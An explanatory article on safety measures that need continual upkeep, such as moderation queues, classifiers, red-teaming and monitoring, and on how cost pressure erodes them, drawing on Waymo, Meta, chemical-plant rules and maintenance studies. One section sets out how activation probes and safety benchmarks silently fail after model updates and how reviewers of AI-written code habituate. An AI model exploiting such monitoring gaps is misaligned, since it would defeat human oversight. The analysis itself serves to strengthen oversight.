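# Safety Measures That Need Continual Upkeep, and How They Decay Under Cost Pressure

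## Which safety measures are bought once, and which need continual spending?

A safety measure is anything an organisation puts in place to make harm less likely or less severe. Some measures, such as a steel cover over a saw blade, cost money mainly to build. Others, such as a team that checks reported posts, protect people only while someone keeps paying wages, running computers or supplying updates, so they can weaken even if nobody removes them.

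In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff first. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed and some answers were late, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo announced a software change so that its cars would need less help in an outage, and most of the work on such a change ends once the update reaches the fleet. Hiring more staff to answer requests would have been a continuing expense, because Waymo would have had to pay them between outages too.

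### The terms

A change like Waymo's is a *one-time measure*, meaning that its main cost comes when it is built and it then works with little further spending. Extra staff would be a *recurring measure*, which protects only while someone keeps paying for people, computing power or updates. *Upkeep* is the continuing work and money that keep a measure at its intended strength, and *decay* is the loss of protection over time when upkeep falls short. *Cost pressure* is any pressure to spend less or move faster, whether it comes from thin margins, debt, earnings targets, competing uses of money or a race to release. Even a rich company is under cost pressure if it is hurrying to beat a rival.

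Workplace safety specialists have long used a similar distinction. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard in this order: removing it, replacing it with something safer, engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, administrative controls (training, job rotation, rest breaks), and protective equipment such as respirators. Engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, whereas training and protective equipment need "significant and ongoing effort" from workers and supervisors. An older NIOSH page, *Economic Factors*, says that short-term cost is generally highest at the top of the ranking and long-term cost is highest at the bottom.

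Suppose a guard costs F₁ to install and u₁ a year to maintain, while training and protective gear cost less to set up (F₂) but more each year (u₂). The guard becomes cheaper overall after (F₁ − F₂) / (u₂ − u₁) years. With invented figures of $20,000 plus $500 a year for the guard, and $2,000 plus $5,000 a year for training and gear, that takes four years. A manager who must show savings within two years will choose training and gear, whose yearly cost then comes up for review in every budget.

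The *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) in the US Code of Federal Regulations classify safety measures by what they need to function rather than by how often they require spending. Passive measures, such as dikes and blast walls, need no human, mechanical or other energy input. Active measures, such as alarms and sensors, need mechanical or other energy input, and procedural measures consist of policies, training and emergency response. Passive measures are mostly one-time purchases and procedural measures are mostly recurring expenses. Alarms involve both, since a plant buys the hardware once but must keep it powered and keep someone within earshot.

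### Four recurring measures

A *review queue* is a set of cases waiting for a person to judge them. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, each reviewer works through a queue of posts that software missed or could not settle, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Meta says it prioritizes posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. The company pays for reviewers' time day after day, and some of that time comes from contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). *Remote assistance*, in which staff at a distance respond to requests for help from a driverless vehicle without normally driving it, also runs on a review queue.

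When a queue is understaffed, someone outside the company usually notices a delay, such as a car stuck at a junction or a user getting no reply, but can't see the staffing behind it. A case record in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, is unusual in showing the role of staffing. Meta had removed a post from a news outlet and sent it to a channel for possible re-examination. The post got no additional human review, partly "due to the capacity allocated to the market" and partly because other posts in the queue had higher priority scores.

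In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developers can fix the faults. The developer pays for testers and computing in rounds, typically before a release, after a large change, or when new methods of attack appear. If the rounds stop, perhaps only the testers will know. Unless the developer publishes what it tested, an outsider cannot tell whether a test found nothing or never took place.

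A *classifier* is a model that sorts content or requests into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Running one takes some computing for every item, and keeping it accurate means retraining it on newly labelled examples whenever the material has changed enough to matter. At Meta, many of the labels come from reviewers, who mark which policy a post violates as part of their ordinary work. Meta uses their decisions to refine the software, and its *How technology helps prioritize review* calls this loop "vital to keeping our systems current". If nobody retrains a classifier, it still returns answers at its usual speed, so people will notice that the answers have got worse only if they check a sample by hand.

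Monitoring, which means watching a system in use for signs of failure or misuse, takes computing and storage around the clock, plus people who read the alerts and have the authority to act on them. A company also relies on monitoring to learn that its other measures have failed, so if monitoring lapses, the company may not notice that lapse or the other failures. Facebook had a similar problem in 2020, when the pandemic sent its reviewers home and it prioritized removing harmful posts over some measurement. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, acknowledged that for that quarter the company could not calculate how common violent content and adult nudity were on its services.

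### The measures compared

Cutting upkeep rarely does visible damage the same day. The *grace period* is the time between the cut and the first visible harm, when the cut seems harmless. The table compares the four recurring measures with three one-time ones. Its entries are rough judgments based on how each measure works, and a particular guard or classifier may behave differently.

| Measure | Type of cost | Speed of decay | Delay before harm shows (grace period) | Ease of cutting quietly | Outside enforcement |
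|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical guard | Mostly at installation; some inspection | Slow wear over years | Short once the guard is gone, though it depends on chance | Low: anyone nearby can see the gap | Strong where workplace inspectors visit |
| Redesigned component | Design and tooling | Slow, at the pace of ordinary wear | Long | Low: going back takes another redesign | Strong for products that need approval or face recalls |
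| Software fix | Development and testing | None in the code itself; the fit worsens as conditions change | Days to months | Medium: a later update can undo it | Strong for driverless cars, weak for much other software |
| Human review queue | Wages, every day | Hours to weeks, as the backlog grows | Minutes for a stopped car; weeks or more for posts | Medium: staffing is private, but delays are not | Patchy: outsiders see delays more easily than headcount |
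| Repeated red-teaming | Testers and computing, per round | In jumps, with each new model or attack | Until someone else finds the fault | High: a shorter round looks much like a full one | Limited, especially on how often to repeat |
| Retrained classifier | Labels and computing, per round | Weeks to months; faster against people who adapt | Weeks to months | High: the old version keeps running | Limited |
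| Monitoring | Computing and staff, continuously | Immediate if switched off; gradual if alerts go unread | Until some other failure comes to light | High: no alerts can pass for no trouble | Strong in some industries, limited for AI systems |

The entries in the enforcement column depend as much on law as on the nature of the measures. Monitoring, for example, can be enforced from outside. The Code of Federal Regulations gives owners of covered chemical plants until May 10, 2027 to provide standby or backup power for the equipment that monitors for accidental releases. This rule directly protects the upkeep of a recurring measure, and it applies before a leak shows that the monitors have failed.

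### A difference of degree

One way to place a measure on the scale is to ask how much protection would remain a year after all spending on it stopped. A machine guard would probably still provide most of its protection, while a review queue would provide none from the first day. A classifier falls between them because a firm can train it once and leave it running, but it becomes less accurate as the material it sorts grows less like its training examples.

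Even a machine guard needs some upkeep. NIOSH lists machine guards among well-designed controls whose operating costs are frequently lower over the long term, but those costs are not zero, because bolts loosen and panels crack. NIOSH advises workers and supervisors to evaluate all their controls regularly. The definition of "mechanical integrity" in chemical-safety law requires process equipment to be "properly installed, maintained, and replaced". A pressure vessel, which those rules class as a passive measure, still has to be inspected for corrosion.

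Software fixes are harder to classify, because code does not wear out but the conditions it must handle keep changing. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars had trouble in construction zones. The company's federal recall filing in June described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars began returning to freeways in late July, after an update to scene recognition and routing (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). On November 5 three of them drove into an active closure on Highway 101. Six days later the California Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, noting that the incursion came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California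 freeways following series of troubling incidents*).

Waymo answered that the incidents the department flagged had involved no injuries or collisions. The sequence also doesn't prove that the July update decayed, since the update may never have covered a closure like the one on Highway 101. Either way, Waymo needed another fix, so the effect on its budget is much the same. Waymo's fleet is spreading to 15 or more US cities, and its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Each update may be a one-time measure, but having to keep writing them is a recurring expense.

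Someone can also undo a one-time measure in an afternoon, by unbolting a guard or rolling software back to an earlier version. NIOSH therefore says that the best engineering controls, among other things, prevent users from modifying or interfering with them and do not make the work harder. People have a reason on every shift to remove a guard that slows production. Unlike decay, removal requires someone to act on a particular day, and it leaves a gap that an inspector can find.

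### Cuts, dilution and substitution

Protection from a recurring measure can weaken because someone cuts it, because the workload outgrows it, or because something worse takes its place.

A *cut* is a decision to spend less on a safety measure. Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers who judge 10,000 cases a day, or 100 each. If it dismisses half of them, the remaining 50 must judge 200 each. *Dilution* is the weakening that occurs when the workload grows faster than the safety staff or budget. If the firm keeps all 100 reviewers and the cases double to 20,000, each reviewer must also judge 200. Dilution can occur even when the budget rises. With 150 reviewers and 30,000 cases, each reviewer still has 200 cases, though the firm can truthfully announce that it has increased its safety staff by half.

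Reviewers are equally rushed in all three examples, but outsiders can detect a cut more easily than dilution. A cut has a date and shows up as lay-offs or a smaller budget. Detecting dilution requires figures for both staffing and workload, and companies often keep at least one of them private. Waymo wrote after the blackout that its confirmation procedure dated from early deployment and that it was adjusting the procedure "to match our current scale", which sounds like dilution. But at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Without that ratio, outsiders can't tell whether staffing per car had been falling for months or whether staffing was normal and the day's workload was exceptional. Restoring last year's budget reverses a cut, but correcting dilution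 requires a budget that rises with the workload.

*Substitution* means replacing one recurring measure with another, such as human reviewers with an AI system. (In NIOSH's ranking, it means swapping a hazardous material for a safer one.) It may raise or lower protection, and spending figures don't show which. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules over the next few years. In a statement carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company said it would rely less on outside vendors but keep some human reviewers. By June it was aiming to have AI do more than 90 percent of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

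Employees and management disagree about the result. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports staff accounts of "skeleton teams", some at half or two-thirds of their former size, and of AI systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts can be true, because average accuracy across all posts can improve while accuracy on harder cases in smaller languages gets worse. Shrinking the teams is also a cut to moderation if the AI has not taken over all the work those people did.

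Facebook's results split in a similar way in 2020, when the pandemic left it with fewer reviewers and it relied more on software. Its actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in a single quarter, which Rosen attributed to better automation in several languages. Over the same quarter, actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. The shortage of reviewers can't explain the whole decline, because the figure was 5 million at the end of 2019, before the pandemic sent anyone home. The number of removals is also an imperfect measure of protection, since it depends on how much bad content there is and how many removals are mistaken.

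Replacing human reviewers with an AI system can also weaken that system. If the reviewers' decisions supply the labels for retraining it, the firm loses that supply unless it keeps paying some people to judge posts by hand.

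## Why does a safety measure stop working when nobody updates it?

A recurring safety measure can weaken even when its budget and staffing stay the same. The material a classifier sorts, the model a monitor watches and the systems a test compares can all change. The people who supervise machines can also get used to nothing going wrong.

A hypothetical classifier catches 95 percent of harmful items at launch. Each month, 3 percent of the harmful items still in a familiar form change into new forms, and the classifier catches only 40 percent of those. After *t* months, a share 0.97^*t* of harmful items is still in a familiar form, so the classifier catches 0.95 × 0.97^*t* + 0.40 × (1 − 0.97^*t*) of all harmful items, or 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.97^*t*. The table gives the catch rate just before any retraining due that month.

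| Months since launch | Never retrained | Retrained every 6 months | Retrained every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 12 | 78% | 86% | 90% |

If 10,000 harmful items arrive every month, the classifier misses about 500 a month at launch and about 2,200 a month a year later. Retraining every three months keeps the catch rate at about 90 percent or better if each round restores the full 95 percent. To restore it, someone must find and label examples of the new forms, which the old classifier is worst at finding.

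### New words and new material

Moderation systems often miss toxic sentences that use new slang. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 624 Chinese sentences, 490 of them toxic, that contained newly coined or repurposed terms. One such term literally means "country girl" but is used to insult feminists. Five commercial moderation services caught between 0 and 26 percent of the toxic sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 56 percent, and its overall accuracy was 65 percent on these sentences, compared with 93 percent on sentences without new terms.

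Newer models close much of the gap, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 92 percent. A small model that the researchers trained to look up unfamiliar terms on the web caught 93 percent, so paying for searches can replace some retraining. But the researchers chose the sentences because they contained new terms, so the results measure how much protection a changed item loses, not how many items change each month.

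Retraining works well in some settings. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts which Stack Exchange questions will attract engagement. Its performance declined gradually when it was trained only once, but jumped back up after each quarterly retraining, much like that of the invented classifier.

The results for fraud detection are less encouraging. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detectors over four successive periods using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fraud cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. Without retraining, a detector's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6 to 10 percent higher than the unretrained detector in each period, but their scores also fell.

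F1 can also exaggerate decay. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But F1 for a category tends to fall as the category becomes rarer, even if the model is no worse. One model in the study labelled every post harmless, and its F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that hateful posts shrank from about half of the sample to under a third. Working back from these figures suggests that GPT-4o caught roughly 81 percent of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31 to 36 percent.

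The same researchers ran a second experiment that avoids this problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined synonym, so the right verdict stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9 percent of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10 percent.

### Adversaries who adapt

A filter can go out of date because slang changes, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Fraudsters and malware writers also change their material partly because filters block it, so a filter that works well can become outdated faster.

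*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a 14-month test of a malware detector. The researchers trained it on the first three months of files, then compared an unchanged copy with one that they retrained monthly. Families absent from the original training set grew from 1.3 percent of a month's malware to 18 percent. The unchanged detector caught 70 to 96 percent of this unfamiliar malware, depending on the month, and 97 to 99 percent of malware from known families. In the last two months, it caught 96.2 percent of all malware and the retrained copy caught 99.5 percent, so the unchanged detector missed more than seven times as many malicious files.

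Detectors vary widely in how often they need retraining. *MANTIS* (2025) recommends retraining its deployed detector of malicious web domains at least every two weeks, because precision declines noticeably after 14 days. The operators retrain it daily because they can afford to. *DRIFT* (2026) found that detectors of malware-generated domain names, when trained on 2023 data, began with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years. Yearly retraining gave "at best, short-lived improvements".

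Other detectors have lasted longer. A phishing detector described in *AURA* (2026) had an F1 of 0.98 on emails from 2017 and 0.92 on emails from 2025. In *PP3D* (2025), a detector of scam web pages caught 97.8 percent of attacks collected well after its training data, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of harmless pages. These detectors may have lasted longer because a scam has to look convincing to a person, which limits how much its makers can change it, whereas few people read machine-generated domain names.

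### A new model behind an old monitor

Some monitors depend on the exact system they protect. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity rather than its text, for example, to flag harmful requests. When a developer updates the model, that internal activity can shift while the probe stays the same.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety tasks on two open-weight models, left them unchanged, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update, for a total of 2,520 combinations. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, caused a drop that large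 in 43 to 54 percent of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between the two kinds of update.

AUC can miss a different failure because it doesn't depend on the fixed threshold a probe uses to flag items. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the probe flags more harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and then applied 16 public model updates. In the worst case the rate rose to 15 percent, although AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. None of those probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

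For a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, that worst case means about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If people review the alarms, a routine model update has made their workload about fifteen times larger, so their review is diluted even though the number of users hasn't grown. In one other comparison, the false-alarm rate fell by at least half, so the probe became more lenient than its operator intended.

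The repairs take little work. Duan realigned the old probes with the updated model without new labels, which fixed all 111 stale cases in the repair test. Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. Someone still has to check after every update, and a team that looks only at AUC may conclude that no repair is needed.

### Tests that lose their meaning

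Evaluators often reuse a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, because new questions cost money. Over time, the questions may leak into web pages that developers use to train their models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that scores then partly reflect memorization and overstate ability. A model can therefore pass a safety test and still give unsafe answers to questions that were not in its training data.

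A benchmark can also *saturate*, meaning that the best models' scores become too close to tell the models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 60 language benchmarks. It divided the gap between the first and fifth best models' scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

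That count depends on the researchers' debatable choice to treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which was meant to keep very large tests from dominating. Suppose the top model scores 90 percent and the fifth 88 percent on a test with 10,000 questions. If the test counts as 100 questions, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which is high saturation. If it counts as 10,000, R is 4.5 and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

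The effect of age is also uncertain. About 43 percent of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

These were mostly tests of general ability. For safety tests, Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared models' rankings on four fixed hate-speech benchmarks with their rankings on the dated Reddit posts. The correlations ran from −0.15 to −0.28, with confidence intervals that included zero, so there was no sign that a good score on the fixed tests predicted a good score on language as it changed. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes one remedy, drawing new questions from recent sources, which makes the test a recurring expense.

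### Attention and skill

People who monitor machines also become less reliable. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that in Mackworth's experiments, which began in 1948, observers became less likely to notice brief signals the longer they watched. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites realistic studies of automated driving in which drivers also became worse at detecting critical events over time. These studies are evidence against critics who argue that the effect comes from the artificial watch imposed in the laboratory.

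Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. They had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether its actions followed a rule. The waits between actions ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. People responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest, but their accuracy stayed near 90 percent. The researchers excluded trials without a response, about a tenth of the total, so the accuracy figure leaves out any actions people missed altogether. The longest wait was also far shorter than the hours or days that can separate real alarms.

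Frequent decisions can also dull attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30 percent in the earlier part of each person's record to 37 percent in the later part. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines in the most experienced tenth of reviews than in the least experienced tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

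The AI-written code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no direct measure of its quality. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog, so dilution of reviewers' attention may explain part of what looks like habit.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a system in which each case sent to a reviewer uses up some of that reviewer's limited attention. In the model, sending more routine cases for review can increase the number of dangerous ones that get through. This suggests that adding human checks without adding reviewers can reduce protection, though the result was not based on observing reviewers.

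People's skills may fade too, which matters if they have to take over when a machine fails. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it in the three months after. The doctors were not randomly assigned, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

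A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI use and 27.2 percent after. The Norwegian and Polish findings may be compatible. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of up to 24 percent in the odds of finding a polyp, and the Polish interval includes a fall as small as 11 percent in the odds of finding an adenoma.

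### Why dashboards mislead

A safety dashboard often counts what a measure caught, such as posts removed or prompts blocked. If the hypothetical classifier receives 10,000 harmful items a month and isn't retrained, its monthly count falls from 9,500 to about 7,800 over the year. The count would fall by the same amount if the classifier still caught 95 percent but the number of harmful items dropped by 18 percent. A manager who sees only the count can't tell whether there are fewer harmful items or the classifier is missing more of them.

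The number of harmful items caught can also stay steady while the classifier decays. If harmful items grew by about 22 percent over the year, the classifier would still catch about 9,500 a month, but the number it missed would rise from 500 to about 2,650.

To measure the classifier's catch rate, someone has to independently label a fresh random sample of all items, including those the classifier let through. This is expensive when harm is rare, because the sample must be large. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains only about ten harmful items, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 95 percent from one of 78 percent. Labeling 100,000 items would yield about 100 harmful ones, which is probably enough.

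Pinterest reduces this cost, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. Every day the company samples its content, favouring items that many people saw or that its safety models rate as risky. It then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of selection, and estimates *prevalence*, the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule. When detections fall, there is probably less harmful material if prevalence falls too, but the detector is probably missing more if prevalence rises.

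Pinterest uses a language model to label sampled content for less than a tenth of the cost of human review alone. The model's mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1 percent of views go to violating content, wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of harmless content nearly doubles the measured prevalence. Pinterest therefore checks the model's labels against human judgments before launch. It keeps checking afterwards because both the model and the content can change, so the sampling that reveals decay in other measures also needs continual upkeep.

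### Safety arguments that need re-examining

A company may know that a measure has weakened and still cite last year's test results as evidence of safety. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), this argument is largely settled in traditional engineering once the system meets fixed requirements. It doesn't stay settled for a product built on another company's language model, because the supplier can update the model without notice. After an update, the old evidence describes a model that is no longer in use.

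A *dynamic safety case* is one that its owners re-examine as evidence changes. Safety engineers have long considered this re-examination basic, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes recent work on safety cases for AI alignment for leaving it out. The paper cites a 2008 complaint about "safety case shelf-ware", meaning documents that sit unused once written.

Engineers working on automated vehicles attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims in a safety case. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) explains that an indicator is a measurement that tests whether the assumptions behind a claim still hold. For the hypothetical classifier, the claim might be that it catches at least 90 percent of harmful items, and the indicator would be its catch rate on a fresh labelled sample. Without retraining,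 the claim becomes false shortly after the third month. A team that samples monthly would probably find out in the fourth or fifth month, while a team that samples yearly would rely on the false claim for almost nine months.

A system may still be safe when an indicator is breached. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats a breach as a sign that the safety argument may need updating, and bases the changes mainly on data from vehicles in operation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes software methods for identifying which parts of an argument an update affects and for using cost estimates to choose which evidence to regenerate first.

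People must do most of the remaining work. They choose indicators and thresholds, oversee the labelling of samples, find out why an indicator changed, repeat the affected tests and judge whether the new results still support the claim. Lee and colleagues also propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each safety case and that a registry keep the approved versions, which would add staff costs outside the company. If a company pays for the indicators but not for people to investigate breaches, it will know its argument is out of date but have nobody to revise it.

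## Why is upkeep cut before other spending?

Protection can decay even when the budget for its upkeep stays constant, and many managers say they would cut such spending if money were short. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, asked 401 senior financial executives what their companies might do if a quarter's earnings looked likely to miss their target. Eighty percent said they would reduce discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, the most common of nine answers. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value.

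Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, and they described what they would do, not what they had done. The question also grouped maintenance with research and advertising, so the answers don't show which a company would cut first. But one finance chief's reason applies well to upkeep: auditors can second-guess a company's accounting, but they can't readily challenge its ordinary spending decisions.

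### Certain savings and invisible accidents

Cutting recurring measures also saves more money. In the earlier machine guard example, removing the guard would save only $500 a year in maintenance, because the purchase price has already been spent. Cutting the training and protective gear would save ten times as much, starting this year.

The benefit of upkeep is much harder to see than its cost. Suppose full monitoring keeps a plant's chance of a major accident at 1 percent a year, and halving the monitoring staff doubles that chance. The plant would have an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a major accident, compared with 90 percent at full staffing. A manager who made the cut could report a saving every year and would probably see no major accident in those ten years.

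Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They argue that most organisations reward people who rescue late projects or restart a broken production line, rather than people whose maintenance prevented a crisis. The rescuers rise to senior posts and tend to favour others like themselves.

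### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen case studies, in industries including chemicals, oil and cars, to find out why so many improvement programmes fail. They treat *capability*, roughly the usable output that a process yields per hour of work, as a stock that rises with investment and declines without it, because machines wear and procedures go out of date. People must therefore keep putting time into maintenance, training and improvement. For a safety measure, the equivalent stock is the protection it provides.

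When output falls short of its target, managers can press people to work longer or faster, which raises output at once. Repenning and Sterman call this the *Work Harder* loop. In the *Work Smarter* loop, managers instead have people fix the causes of breakdowns and defects, which raises output later. The delay is a few months for something simple, such as the yield of machines in a workshop, and can be several years for product development.

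People can work harder only until they run out of spare hours. They then take time from maintenance and training for production, which is the *Shortcuts* loop. Output rises immediately, but capability falls later, as the machines wear. During this delay, supervisors who put off maintenance often produce more and spend less.

When capability does fall, output misses its target again, and people cut maintenance time further. Repenning and Sterman call this self-reinforcing process the *Reinvestment* loop. The loop can also help a firm with high capability, which meets its targets with time to spare and can use that time for further improvement. The *capability trap* is the downward version, in which each shortcut creates the need for another.

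Repenning and Sterman simulated a hypothetical process twice from the same starting point. When workers moved time from improvement to production, output rose at first, then fell as the loss of capability outweighed the extra hours. When workers moved time from production to improvement, output dipped and then settled at a permanently higher level. Anyone who judged by the early results would therefore choose the strategy that produces less in the long run.

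Experience can reinforce the mistake. Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers gain two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees six extra hours of output, concludes that workers had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of pressure on their effort by a factor of three. When the skipped training and maintenance later reduce capability, the manager applies more pressure because it seemed to work last time.

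### How long a cut looks free

Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014), in *Making the Numbers?*, express the leaking stock as an equation, in which the change in capability equals investment minus erosion. Applied to a safety measure, it becomes:

change in protection = spending − decay rate × protection

If one unit of spending buys one unit of protection, and protection decays by 10 percent a month, a firm must spend 10 units a month to keep protection at 100. If it halves its spending to 5, protection falls towards 50, where 5 units a month exactly replace what decays. After *t* months, protection is 50 + 50e^(−0.1*t*). A measure that decays by 1 percent a month needs only 1 unit of spending a month, and after the same halving its protection is 50 + 50e^(−0.01*t*).

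| Months after spending is halved | Protection at 10% decay a month | Protection at 1% decay a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 87 | 99 |
| 6 | 77 | 97 |
| 12 | 65 | 94 |
| 24 | 55 | 89 |

If trouble becomes visible once protection drops below 80, the grace period is about 5 months for the fast-decaying measure and 51 months for the slow one. Chance also matters in practice, because a weakened measure may go untested for years.

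Fast-decaying measures are more exposed to cost pressure because even a short cut damages them. Six months at half spending lowers the fast-decaying measure's protection by 23 points and the slow one's by only 3. The fast-decaying measure also needs ten times the upkeep, so a manager looking for savings will find more there. People should notice its decline sooner, but only if they measure protection directly. With slow decay, harm may appear four years later, when whoever made the cut has changed jobs and nobody connects the harm to it.

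Protection recovers gradually after the firm restores the old budget. After a year at half spending, the fast-decaying measure stands at 65, and six months at the original 10 units a month raises it only to 81. Getting back to 100 within three months takes about 20 units a month. The firm saved 60 units during the year and spends 30 extra on this faster recovery, so it still comes out ahead unless something went wrong while protection was low.

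The equation therefore produces a trap only when there is also feedback, such as breakdowns that use up the time meant for preventing them.

### Maintenance at Du Pont and BP

Chemical plants have the same feedback. Repenning and Sterman report that in 1991 Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the industry's best performers. It found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value, yet its plants' uptime was 10 to 15 percent lower.

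Repenning and Sterman trace such results to cost cuts like those that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Plants must repair critical equipment when it breaks, so a maintenance manager who has to save money cuts preventive work, training and upgrades. Breakdowns increase, and mechanics move from planned maintenance to repairs. Operators who are behind on production become less willing to stop a working machine for servicing, which leads to more breakdowns. The plant eventually spends more on maintenance even though its equipment has become less reliable.

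A Du Pont team turned this explanation into a game in which staff ran a simulated plant. Players who chose planned maintenance saw costs rise and uptime fall before both improved. By the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20 percent at the plants that adopted the programme and risen by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that had not. The adopting plants may have had keener managers, which would explain some of the difference. Company-wide job cuts then weakened the programme and limited its spread, even though it was saving money.

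At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, cost cutting in the 1980s led to the same spiral. Staff introduced the game in 1994, and maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. Over the following years, the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by about three quarters. One team stopped the refinery burning off butane, a problem its members had known how to solve for eight years. The fix took two weeks and $5,000, and saved $1.5 million a year.

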